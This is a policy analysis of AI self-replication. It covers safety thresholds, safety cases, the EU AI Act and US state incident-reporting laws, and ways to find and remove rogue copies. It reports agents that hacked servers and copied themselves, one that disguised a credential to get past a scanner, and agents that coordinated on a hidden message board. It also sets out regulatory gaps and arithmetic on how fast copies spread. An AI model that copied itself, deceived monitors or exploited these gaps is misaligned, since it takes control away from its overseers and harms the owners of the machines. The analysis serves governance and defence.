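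Removing the replication threshold matters less in practice than it appears to on paper. Version 3.0 keeps the ASL-3 protections because of chemical and biological weapons, so the weights did not become easier to steal. But the change removed a reason to test for replication and publish the result. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and the two sections that METR reviewed in the autumn cover misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. Readers have no threshold against which to check what the company says about how well its newest models can copy themselves.

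### Whether automatic scaling counts

When a cluster starts more instances of a program to meet demand, it follows a rule that an engineer set in advance, and nobody approves each new instance. If the program is an AI agent that manages the cluster itself, as in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, this looks a lot like an AI system copying itself without human approval.

A ban could treat the engineer's rule as standing permission. That would make ordinary scaling legal, but it might also allow an agent with orders to keep a service available to start a dozen spare copies as a precaution. If the ban instead required separate approval for each copy, much of the cloud industry would be in breach as soon as it hosted agents.

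A workable rule would require the permission to state where copies may run, how many and for how long. An agent limited to ten instances on one cluster could start the tenth without asking, but starting an eleventh, or even one copy on a machine outside the cluster, would be a violation. Cluster software already records such events, so this rule would be easier to check than one that depends on the agent's intent.

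Russell and his co-authors suggest that a good red line should be clear, obviously justified and valid everywhere. They acknowledge that some of their examples fall short, such as the ban on advice about weapons of mass destruction, because whether advice is effective depends on who receives it. They don't discuss self-replication in these terms, but a broad ban on it has the same problem. Most people would see nothing wrong with Alice's copy or with ordinary scaling. Far more would object to an agent that installs itself on a machine without the owner's consent, or beyond the reach of the people responsible for it. A ban limited to these cases would meet the researchers' criteria much better than a ban on all self-replication.

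### Open-weight models

The Beijing statement proposes that governments register models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability, and be able to limit the distribution of dangerous ones. It would also bar developers from global markets unless an international audit found that their home country's rules met a common standard. These measures could stop a developer from releasing a model, but they can't recall one that people have already downloaded.

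Small models would be the hardest to cover. A limit on computing power set to cover the most advanced systems would exclude the 14-billion-parameter model that copied itself in the Fudan tests. A limit on capability could include it, but somebody would have to test every small model before publication, along with the modified versions that others make.

Because replication relies on ordinary technical skills, a strict capability ban would in effect stop developers from publishing good coding models. Its supporters can point out that a developer's other controls no longer work once the weights are public. But the ban would harm everyone who uses such models legitimately, including countries with no large AI company. Both the Beijing scientists and the political leaders who issued a joint appeal in September 2026 want to preserve broad access to the benefits of AI, but neither group explains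 how to do that without releasing the most capable open models.

Z.ai, which has signed the *Global Call*, developed GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that spread a smaller model across emulated devices in Anthropic's test. The call doesn't endorse a ban on self-replication, so a company can sign it and support red lines in general without agreeing to that ban.

A ban on the act of self-replication is more realistic for open-weight models because it can apply to people. A court can judge a person who releases a self-copying agent onto other people's machines, whatever model the agent runs. The ban helps less when nobody intended the copying or nobody can identify who started it.

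### Whether a hacking or research threshold is enough

A company might argue that it doesn't need a separate threshold for replication. An agent has to break into other people's machines to spread to them, so a limit on hacking ability would apply first, and a system capable of evading every attempt at removal would already have reached the threshold for automated research. The FAQ quotes OpenAI's rule on hacking, which says the company would halt development of a model with critical hacking ability until it had specified adequate safeguards.

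In experiments by Air and colleagues, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4 usually broke in but rarely or never left a working copy, so hacking and copying don't always go together. An agent with valid credentials or a rented server doesn't need to hack anything to copy itself. Anthropic also has no hacking threshold to rely on. Version 2.2 of its policy listed hacking as an ability to investigate, without a fixed limit, and the tables in versions 3.0 and 3.4 have no row for it.

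The threshold for automated research is too high to catch models that can copy themselves. Under version 3.4, a model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. Qwen3.6-27B is far from meeting either condition, yet it copied itself along a chain of rented servers.

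These cases may be too small for a policy on catastrophic risk. The RSP addresses existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, while a chain of copies on a few servers is a problem for the servers' owners and the police. That is a fair reason to leave out the first successful copy, but not to leave out a system that could keep many copies running while people tried to remove them, which is the danger Anthropic itself described in 2024. Such a system could be cheap and numerous enough to do this without being able to replace a research department.

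The most useful threshold would probably lie between the two, at the point where a system could keep up its numbers by paying for machines or taking them over and replacing the copies that defenders delete. RepliBench already tests several of these abilities, and models were still weak at some of them in 2025, so a threshold set there would have given developers time to prepare.

### Verifying a breach

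The *Global Call*'s FAQ suggests enforcement through an international treaty, national regulators with licences and penalties, and an independent technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It also points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of all the chemical weapons that governments had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes.

The analogy is more encouraging about diplomacy than about inspection. Inspectors can confirm that a tonne of nerve agent is gone by watching it burn, but they can't learn whether other copies of a weights file exist by watching a company delete one. Inspectors of AI systems would therefore spend most of their time examining the models' abilities and the companies' controls.

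It is much harder to show through testing that a model can't copy itself than to show that it can. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, GPT-5 failed in all 47 runs in which it didn't refuse, but its true success rate could still be about 6%. To establish with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in a thousand, the researchers would have needed about 3,000 failures in a row. At an hour per run, a large company could afford that. But the result would apply only to the instructions and harness they used, and Guan and colleagues got a whole worm to work by building a better harness around a modest-sized model.

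A developer may also put too little effort into testing. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as giving the model several attempts and keeping the best. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. For replication, though, allowing several attempts makes a large difference, as in RepliBench's scores.

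Inspectors who looked for acts of self-replication instead could rarely tell from logs alone whether a copy was authorised. They would also need a record of who approved what, which the inspected company would have to keep for its agents. Even with that record, they would miss the copies that worry people most, which would be on machines that no inspector visits.

### Safety cases

The Beijing scientists wanted developers to demonstrate convincingly that their systems would not cross the red lines. Russell and his co-authors suggest doing this with a safety case, a tool from aviation and nuclear power. They use the British Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" showing that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

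Anthropic has moved in this direction. Version 2 of its policy drew on safety cases, and the 2026 versions recommend that all frontier developers make "a strong argument" about each danger in the table. Anthropic promises less than it recommends. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, at the sabotage threshold the company commits to describing its models' capabilities and its monitoring. It expects to be able to make the full argument as well, but doesn't guarantee it.

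A safety case against unauthorised replication at a company like OpenAI might claim that agents can't read the weights without two people's approval, that their machines can't reach the internet, that monitors read every run, and that staff stop a run when an alarm is serious. Each claim would need evidence, and three of them had failed at OpenAI by July 2026. The machines used in its hacking tests that month could reach the internet, no reasoning monitor covered those tests, and in June staff had not stopped a run despite a serious alarm.

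The main benefit of a safety case written by OpenAI in May would have come before July, when even a persuasive case could easily have turned out to be wrong. If the case had relied on the agents being isolated from one another, the staff's discovery of the message board on 27 June would have clearly contradicted it. A rule that a run must stop when part of its safety case fails would have taken the decision away from the people on call.

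The method has limits. Russell and his colleagues regard formal proof as the gold standard, and it may be achievable for the rules that govern access to a file, but it is hard to see how anyone could prove how a language model will behave. Anthropic also warns in version 3.4 of its policy that AI systems may soon do much of the research behind a safety assessment, which would make the evidence suspect if those systems are good at deception. METR and Redwood had already faced a mild form of this problem at OpenAI, where the classifier they relied on was one of the models under investigation.

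Safety cases work least well for open-weight models, because a safety case covers a particular use in a particular environment, and a developer that publishes its model's weights doesn't know how or where the model will be used.

### The leaders' appeal of September 2026

The campaigners had worried that no single event would force governments to act. *AI red lines*, a research agenda on the Alignment Forum, argued for drawing red lines early because AI would improve gradually, without a big warning shot, and people might pass the point of no return without noticing. The break-in at Hugging Face came close to being such a warning, and politicians did respond to that summer's incidents.

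Twenty-two political leaders published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September, following a Finnish and Norwegian initiative. The appeal refers to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The leaders want companies to accept mandatory pre-release testing and independent evaluation, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask United Nations members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

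The appeal doesn't mention self-replication or prohibit any behaviour. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the appeal is not binding, doesn't define its thresholds and lacks the signatures of the United States, China, Britain and France. The organisers of the *Global Call* had hoped that by the end of 2026 the General Assembly would take up a resolution on red lines or a group of willing states would start negotiating a treaty. The appeal falls well short of both because it only invites exploration of an institution.

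Apollo Research's objection applies to the leaders' most concrete demand, testing before release, which would have come too late to prevent the break-in. Shared incident reports might have helped more. If a rule had required OpenAI to report the message board in June, someone outside the company could have asked why the test was still running.

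## What the laws require when an AI system copies itself

The European Union and three American states have passed laws that bind the developers of the most advanced models, unlike the leaders' appeal of September 2026, which is not binding. The laws require developers to prepare for dangerous incidents and to report some of them to a public authority, but none bans self-replication. Whether a copied model counts as such an incident depends on the wording of each law.

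A hypothetical case shows how the laws differ. On Wednesday 3 February 2027, an American company discovers that one of its agents has copied the weights of the company's best model to a rented server abroad and started the copy there, but nobody has been hurt. The company sells the model in Europe and the United States, earns several billion dollars a year and used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train it.

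| Law | Must the company report the copy? | To whom | Deadline | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, if the company has signed the Code of Practice | Yes | The Commission's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 5 days (8 February) | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Only if the agent deceived the company in a way that shows a much greater risk of catastrophe | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days (18 February) | $1 million per violation |
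| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours (6 February) | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours (6 February) | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The fines are for breaches of the company's own duties, such as failing to report. None of the four laws makes the copying itself an offence.

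### Europe's five-day deadline

The EU's AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

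The exact deadlines are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. The chapter lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that every signatory must assess, and self-replication as one possible cause. A signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes "(self-)exfiltration of model weights". The glossary defines this as access to the weights, or their transfer from secure storage, "by the model itself and/or an unauthorised actor".

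The company in the example therefore has to report by 8 February, whether or not the copy has done any damage. Its first report must explain what happened, which model was involved and how the company is responding. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report analysing the causes within 60 days after that. An incident counts as resolved once the developer has taken steps to repair the harm, "if possible", and to reduce the risk. It is unclear whether a developer could treat an incident as resolved while a copy it couldn't reach was still running.

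Read literally, the glossary's definition also covers an agent that moves weights to an approved server because staff asked it to. But this is not a security breach, so nobody has to report it. The Code so avoids the main problem with a broad ban on self-replication.

A company that hasn't signed the Code has a better argument for not reporting. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), the Act defines a serious incident as one that results in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition doesn't mention exfiltration. The Commission could argue that losing exclusive control of such valuable weights is serious harm to property, and the company could answer that it still has them.

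Even a signatory might try this argument, because the Act's definitions take precedence over the Code's. The defence would be risky, since the Code explicitly mentions exfiltration and signatories agree to interpret the Code in light of its purpose.

Under the European Union's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

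### Models still in the laboratory

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released. If the copied model in the example were also unreleased, the company might fall outside the European rules. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market and excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

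The exclusion is narrower than it sounds. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model also counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but not those of models with systemic risk. The AI Act may therefore cover an unreleased model that staff use every day as a coding agent, at least if some of them work in the EU. It probably doesn't cover a model that has only been tested.

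The Code also treats different versions of a model together, including versions with few or no safeguards. A developer would struggle to argue that switching off the filters for a test takes a model it sells outside the Code. Under the European Union's *Recital 115*, developers should report serious incidents caused by a model's "development or use", but a recital explains a law and doesn't create duties of its own.

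The American laws avoid this difficulty because they apply to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a large enough model. Their incident forms also include a question about whether the incident involved internal use.

### Why the American states might hear nothing

*California SB 53* (2025) requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three of these apply to a copy only if it has caused harm. One is the exfiltration of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them, "that results in death or bodily injury". Another is a loss of control that causes death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

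The remaining kind, which requires no injury, covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The company's duty to report depends on how the agent got the weights out. If the agent used access that staff had carelessly left open, and recorded what it was doing, the company probably has nothing to report. If the agent disguised the transfer to get past a scanner, as OpenAI's long-running model disguised a credential, the company has to judge whether the deception shows a greater risk of catastrophe. A hidden escape seems a strong case for reporting. But the company makes that judgement itself, and a regulator can't correct it without hearing of the incident.

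The public could easily miss how narrow the duty is. The California State Senate's press release about the bill gives "loss of model control", without mentioning injury, as an example of an incident that companies must report.

New York originally went further. The version that legislators passed in June 2025, described in Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, covered the "escape of the model weights" if the escape provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. It also covered models acting autonomously without a user's request and critical failures of technical controls. The copy in the example would very likely have qualified.

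The governor then negotiated an amendment and signed it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's definition almost word for word. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) notes that the final law has lower fines than the original proposal and omits independent audits and whistleblower protection.

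New York did keep its 72-hour deadline, which starts when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same definition and deadline. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027. In all three states, a developer must warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, for example because the copy has started attacking a hospital.

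The fines are small for the companies they apply to. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined, and for one with $10 billion in revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.01% of that revenue. In each state, only the Attorney General can sue for the fines. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms this for Illinois.

### What the company owed before the copy

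The European Code contains the most specific preventive duties. Signatories must keep a register of every device and location that holds an unreleased model's weights, and set up alerts for copying to devices they don't manage. They must also encrypt the weights and run models in sandboxes to reduce the risk of self-exfiltration. They may replace these measures with others that achieve the same aims.

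The Code's definition of an insider threat includes AI models, so a signatory has to plan for threats from its own agents as well as its staff. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, by contrast, excludes sophisticated insiders. The Code also requires at least one measurable risk level for loss of control that the model has not yet reached. A company that has dropped its threshold for self-replication still needs a threshold for loss of control, but may base it on a different ability.

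The American laws give developers more discretion. In California and New York, a large developer must publish a framework that describes how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer "by internal or external parties". The framework must also cover the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Neither state prescribes particular safeguards, but both can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework.

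This may be the strongest American rule in the example. Suppose the company's framework promised that no agent could read the weights without two people's approval, but the company never put that requirement into practice. An Attorney General could sue over the broken promise even if the company did not have to report the copy itself. But a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

Large developers must also send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. An honest assessment made after 3 February would probably have to mention the copy, so the state might learn of it that way.

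Illinois adds an annual independent audit, but both the audit and the duty to publish a framework start only in 2028. The auditor will see unredacted documents and check whether the company has followed its framework. The company must publish the audit report, with any necessary redactions. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other. That rule could exclude a firm in Accenture's position. Accenture is Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, and the two companies run a joint business group.

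California also protects employees whose work covers the risk of critical safety incidents. They can go to the Attorney General if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or that a catastrophic risk puts the public in specific and substantial danger. For this purpose, the definition of an incident is wider and includes exfiltration that only damages property. This affects which employees are protected, but not what the company must report.

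### Late discovery and slow reports

Every reporting deadline starts when the developer learns of an incident, so a company with poor monitoring may have very little to report. Anthropic found its January break-in about seven months later, and neither a three-day nor a 15-day deadline would have started until then. The European register and copying alerts help because they make a developer more likely to notice a copy.

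Reports are also too slow to stop an agent that keeps copying itself. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, one round of replication took 30 to 60 minutes, which would allow at least 72 rounds before New York's 72-hour reporting deadline. The reporting rules don't require the developer to tell the company that owns the rented server, although that company could shut the server down immediately. A sensible developer would contact that company before the regulator.

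Such reports mainly help regulators learn how incidents happen, and the public will see little of that information. All three states exempt incident reports from their freedom-of-information laws. They will publish annual summaries without company names, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

The Code might help regulators learn about some problems before they become incidents. A signatory must update its safety report to the AI Office if a near miss seriously undermines its reasons for considering the model safe. The message board that OpenAI's staff discovered on 27 June might have met this test, because the company was relying on its agents being isolated from one another. But the Code requires the update only "within a reasonable amount of time", so it might not have been due before the break-in at Hugging Face began two weeks later.

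### Who pays for the damage

If the copy breaks into another company's systems, the state laws don't give the victim a new way to recover its losses. According to the California State Senate, SB 53 creates no new liability for harm caused by AI systems. New York's law rules out private lawsuits over violations and lets a developer argue that someone else is responsible for the harm.

The victim would have to rely on older law. In a negligence claim, it would need to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss. Internal records could be decisive, because a developer whose staff saw an alert and let the test continue, as OpenAI's did in June, would be in a weaker position than one that had no warning. Criminal law is harder to apply, because the main American hacking statute requires intentional access, and a company whose agent ignored its instructions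 can argue that it did not intend the access.

At a hearing in September, U.S. senators pressed for liability after the summer's incidents, and the Federal Trade Commission is investigating AI companies. Neither a hearing nor an investigation establishes who is liable, so a victim still can't be sure of compensation.

### An open-weight model and an unknown person

In a variant of this case, the model is open-weight. An unidentified person downloads it, gives it a harness and starts it on a rented server. The model then copies itself from that server to other machines.

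| Duty | Closed model copied by its developer's agent | Open-weight model started by a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the weights secure | Applies to the developer | Ends when the developer publishes the weights |
| Report exfiltration | Within five days under the European Code | Falls away, because the weights were already public |
| Report serious harm | Applies to the developer | Applies to the developer only if the model is large enough and the developer finds out |
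| Report having started the copy | The developer reports its own agent's actions | None of the four laws places this duty on the stranger |

Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) shows that free open-source models are exempt from some European documentation rules, but those with systemic risk must still follow the rules on evaluation, risk reduction and incident reporting. Signatories of the Code must also look for signs of serious incidents in sources such as police reports, the press and social media. The developer of a very large open model might therefore have to report an attack that it learned about from the news.

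Smaller models may fall outside all four laws. A common estimate of the calculations needed to train a model is six times its parameter count times the number of training tokens. By this measure, a model with 27 billion parameters would reach the European threshold at about 62 trillion tokens and the American one at ten times as many. Yet in tests by Air and colleagues, a model of that size copied itself across rented servers in four countries. California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents with smaller models but don't require it.

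The stranger is not a "frontier developer" either, because the American laws use that term only for whoever trained a large model. If the copies break into other people's machines, the stranger has probably committed a crime, but the police would have to identify the stranger first. Whether they can may depend on what the cloud provider knows about its customer.

A closed model can create nearly the same gap by installing an open model such as Qwen instead of itself, as Claude and GPT did in the same tests. If the agent in the original example had done this, no secret weights would have left the company, and the European rule on exfiltration would not apply. The Code would require the company to report a serious cyberattack, but it might not require a report if the agent had quietly rented a server and set up Qwen on it.

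### China, the White House and the US-China dialogue

In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* names self-replication, but it is a framework for testing models and doesn't require anyone to report when a model copies itself.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary, so it would not by itself expose the company in the example to a fine for keeping quiet. The dialogue between the United States and China is between governments and puts no direct duties on developers, but it could still matter if the rented server were in China, because an American regulator can't order a Chinese host to switch it off.

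### For and against binding rules

One argument for binding rules is that voluntary ones fall short. California's legislators acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks, but found that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The Daily Herald reports that Illinois governor JB Pritzker, before signing his state's law, said the alternative was to "allow a handful of actors to evade accountability". Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes a more cautious aim, to start with transparency and gather the evidence that later regulation would need.

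Opponents object that the rules are burdensome and that there are too many different ones. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* (2025) reports that critics warn New York's bill could slow innovation and fragment national policy. The lawyers Pozza, Scott and White argue that the final act creates another unique state standard, in tension with the Trump administration's efforts.

The three states define an incident in nearly the same words, so a report that meets the 72-hour deadline will also meet California's. Each state can also accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule, if one is ever adopted. The patchwork of state laws is therefore more likely to add costs through audits, fees and separate filings than through incident reporting. A single federal law would reduce those costs.

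The burden could grow as more models reach the thresholds. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about five to 15 companies would have to follow the rules for systemic risk. They warn that hundreds of models could soon exceed the European threshold, many of them no longer among the most advanced. They want the Commission to update the threshold and expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. Raising the threshold would spare companies whose models pose little risk, but it would leave the small models that can already copy themselves even further below it.

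There is a reasonable case for the injury requirement in the American laws. Without it, "unauthorized access" to weights could include an employee opening the wrong folder, and the states would receive many trivial reports. But the requirement excludes the incident a regulator would most want to hear about early, in which a copy is running outside the developer's control but hasn't yet hurt anyone. The European Code screens out trivial cases by requiring a serious breach, and New York's original bill did so by requiring evidence of increased risk. Either approach would let the states learn of an escaped copy before anyone gets hurt.

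## Finding and removing copies that nobody supervises

After a copy is reported to a regulator, somebody still has to stop it by finding the machine it runs on and switching it off, or by cutting off whatever it depends on. In November 2024 METR published the rogue replication threat model, an analysis of agents that would be hard to stop in these ways. According to Air and colleagues' summary, METR treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat.

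### How agents would multiply

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (METR, 2023) describes how an AI agent could fund and copy itself. The agent would make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime, and use it to obtain computing power. It would copy itself and adapt to obstacles. The copies could spend their own income on more copies, faster hardware or further training.

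METR wanted a measure of risk that would still hold after a leak, when the agent would already have its own weights and criminals could train it further, so it did not require the agent to be able to steal them. According to Pan and colleagues, one of the original test tasks was to write a new agent that used OpenAI's hosted model, so the framework also covered copies that did not have the weights. If the developer's security has failed, the remaining obstacles are lack of money, lack of machines, and people who delete the copies.

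Later evidence has weakened some of these obstacles more than others, but money still seems to be a serious one. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, who built RepliBench, concluded in 2025 that the models they had tested posed no credible threat of self-replication. A year later, Claude Opus 4.7 earned nothing in four attempts with $5,000 in starting money. Air and colleagues put the rent for a GPU that can run Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour, so a thousand copies would have to earn $24,000 to $48,000 a day, and payments on that scale would leave a trail.

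But an agent that breaks into a machine doesn't have to pay for it, and the experiments of May 2026 showed that one agent can both break in and make the copy. The last obstacle is the least tested, because nobody tried to delete the copies in those experiments or in the test of the Toronto worm.

### How quickly defenders would have to act

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how quickly copies must be removed. Suppose each copy tries to make another every *T* hours, succeeds with probability *s* and survives for *L* hours on average. On average, it makes *L*/*T* attempts in its lifetime and leaves *Ls*/*T* successors. The number of copies grows only if each leaves more than one successor on average, so *L* must exceed *T*/*s*.

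The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that a chain of Qwen3.6-27B agents crossed four countries, taking an average of about 50 minutes per copy. The model succeeded against the first target 33% of the time. At these rates, defenders would have to remove copies within about 2.5 hours on average to stop them from multiplying.

This calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that targets as weak as the ones in the experiment never run out and that a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one. The table applies the same formula to other results, using 50 minutes per attempt in the first three rows.

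| What is spreading | Chance of success per attempt | Average survival above which numbers grow |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, if its own weights had leaked | 81% | 1 hour |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 2.5 hours |
| Qwen3.5-122B, at the rate of its third round | 6% | 14 hours |
| The Toronto worm | One new copy about every 55 hours | 55 hours |

The last row comes from the worm's average doubling time of 38 hours. An office whose staff noticed an infected machine within a day could outpace that worm, but probably not the others.

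If defenders remove copies fast enough, the copies die out even if some spread before they are caught. If copies of Qwen3.6-27B survived for two hours on average, each would produce an average of 0.8 new copies, and a chain that began on one machine would reach about five machines in total before it ended.

A few overlooked copies can greatly raise the average time that copies survive. Suppose defenders delete most copies after an hour but overlook some of them for ten days, the median time that companies take to detect an intrusion. The average would stay below 2.5 hours only if they overlooked no more than one copy in 160. A single cloud company that didn't look for copies could therefore push the average above 2.5 hours, even if all the others deleted theirs quickly.

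### Thirteen thousand copies in twelve hours

The Decoder reports that in Palisade's public simulator, Opus generated 13,000 replicas within twelve hours when given an unlimited supply of targets. Palisade calls this an upper limit because its test machines had weak defences and the agents knew which ones to attack.

The figure of 13,000 is close to what 16 rounds of 45 minutes each would produce at an 81% success rate, if every copy were as capable as the original. But in the experiments Opus installed Qwen3.5-122B, not itself. If one Opus agent kept working at 81% while its copies managed Qwen's 19%, the same 16 rounds would produce about 65 replicas. The 13,000 figure therefore applies to a scenario in which Opus's own weights leak, and even then it is probably too high, because those weights would probably be harder to move and run than Qwen's.

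A limited supply of vulnerable machines also limits growth. Suppose the copies of Qwen3.6-27B choose targets at random from a fixed set of vulnerable machines and survive for five hours on average. At first, each copy makes about two more. As the machines fill up, more attempts reach machines that already have a copy, and growth stops when about half are occupied. If owners also fix the vulnerability whenever they remove a copy, the copies eventually run out of machines to spread to.

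Finding a target takes time as well. If only one attempt in 100 reached a machine with both a suitable GPU and a usable flaw, and every attempt still took 50 minutes, the limit would rise from 2.5 hours to ten and a half days. Ordinary detection would then be nearly fast enough. The true effect of scarcity is smaller, because an agent could rule out most unsuitable machines in much less than 50 minutes, but nobody has measured that effect.

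Forrester's *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* also stresses that execution takes time even when no human is involved. In a week on a network where every machine had a flaw, the Toronto worm copied itself to only 62% of them.

Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, believes that "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI" once it can copy itself to thousands of computers. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* contrasts this with the view of a critic who compares the test environments to "soft jelly". The arithmetic supports Ladish if vulnerable GPU servers are plentiful and owners take days to notice a copy. Owners often take that long, so the disagreement is mostly about how many vulnerable servers there are.

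### Who can reach which copy

The measures differ in who must act and in whether they work on copies that carry their own weights, copies that carry only instructions, or both.

| Measure | Who must act | Copies with their own weights | Copies with only instructions and files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off the model | The company that hosts it | Not reached | Reached, until they switch to another model |
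| Customer checks | Cloud companies | Reached if they rent machines | Reached if they rent machines |
| Workload monitoring | Cloud companies | Reached on cloud GPUs | Hard to tell from ordinary web applications |
| Agent identifiers | Websites and other services | Reached if they use those services | Reached if they use those services |
| Patching | Owners of machines | Reached if they break in | Reached if they break in |
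| Takedowns | Police, courts and network operators | Reached if they share servers | Reached if they share servers |

None of these measures covers a copy with its own weights that runs quietly on a private machine. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, says a catastrophically dangerous model would very likely be small enough to run on an unmonitored computer cluster. According to the paper, authorities might still intervene if only a limited group had the weights, but not once thousands of people had downloaded them.

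### Copies without weights

A copy that consists only of instructions and files depends on a model provider, and it normally sends the instructions that define the agent with each request. If the provider obtained one copy's files, it could search other customers' traffic for the same text and close all the matching accounts at once.

That search would invade privacy if it involved people reading unrelated conversations, and it would work less well as the agents edited their own files. An agent could also move to a rival provider. To prevent that, providers would have to share descriptions of the agents they block, ideally without sharing anything about innocent customers. Only a few companies currently offer models that make such agents effective over long tasks, so an agreement among them could be quite effective. It would be much less effective once openly available models were good enough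 for those tasks.

The organisation that deploys an agent can limit the damage in advance. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests caps on an agent's resources, total spending and number of copies. These caps have to be set in the cloud account or the payment system, because an agent with broad permissions could change a limit stored in its own files. They don't affect a copy that has found a new account and its own source of money.

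Some people set up agents to fund themselves, for example by doing small jobs or issuing cryptocurrency tokens. No deploying organisation will impose a cap on these agents, because they are meant to be independent, so the practical place to intervene is at payment services and currency exchanges. Investigators can follow cryptocurrency payments between wallets on a public ledger, and an exchange can refuse to convert the proceeds into ordinary money. But an agent that pays for servers and model access in cryptocurrency may never need ordinary money, and many legitimate programs make the same kinds of payment.

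### Customer checks and their status in the United States

A know-your-customer check could stop an agent from renting a machine. In AISI's tests, models failed completely at even a simple check. Such checks are weaker against an agent that uses a stolen account or persuades a person to sign up for it, and they do nothing about hijacked machines.

The United States has proposed making companies that rent out computing infrastructure check their customers' identities, but it does not appear to have put the rule into force. The Department of Commerce published a draft in January 2024. Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024) traces it to an executive order of January 2021 and part of another of October 2023. Each provider would have to keep a written customer identification programme, which the National Law Review compares to the records that banks hold on their customers.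 Providers and their foreign resellers would also have to report foreign customers who train large models that could help with cyberattacks.

The draft rule is poorly suited to rogue copies. A copy runs a finished model and doesn't train a new one, so it would not trigger the rule's reporting requirement. The rule also focuses on foreign customers, so an agent using an American's stolen details might go unnoticed.

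AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* as not finalised, although the entry's text dates from March 2025. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers* is more recent but a weaker source, because the company sells identity checks. It describes the final rule as still unpublished and says providers would have a year to comply after publication. On that schedule, even a rule issued in November 2026 would not bind them until late 2027.

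Checks do exist for the chips themselves. VOVE ID reports that by January 2026 the Department of Commerce had made customer checks a condition of export licences for advanced AI chips. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) describes a customer vetting form for the chip-making industry. These rules help the government learn who buys or makes the chips, but not who rents one for a few hours.

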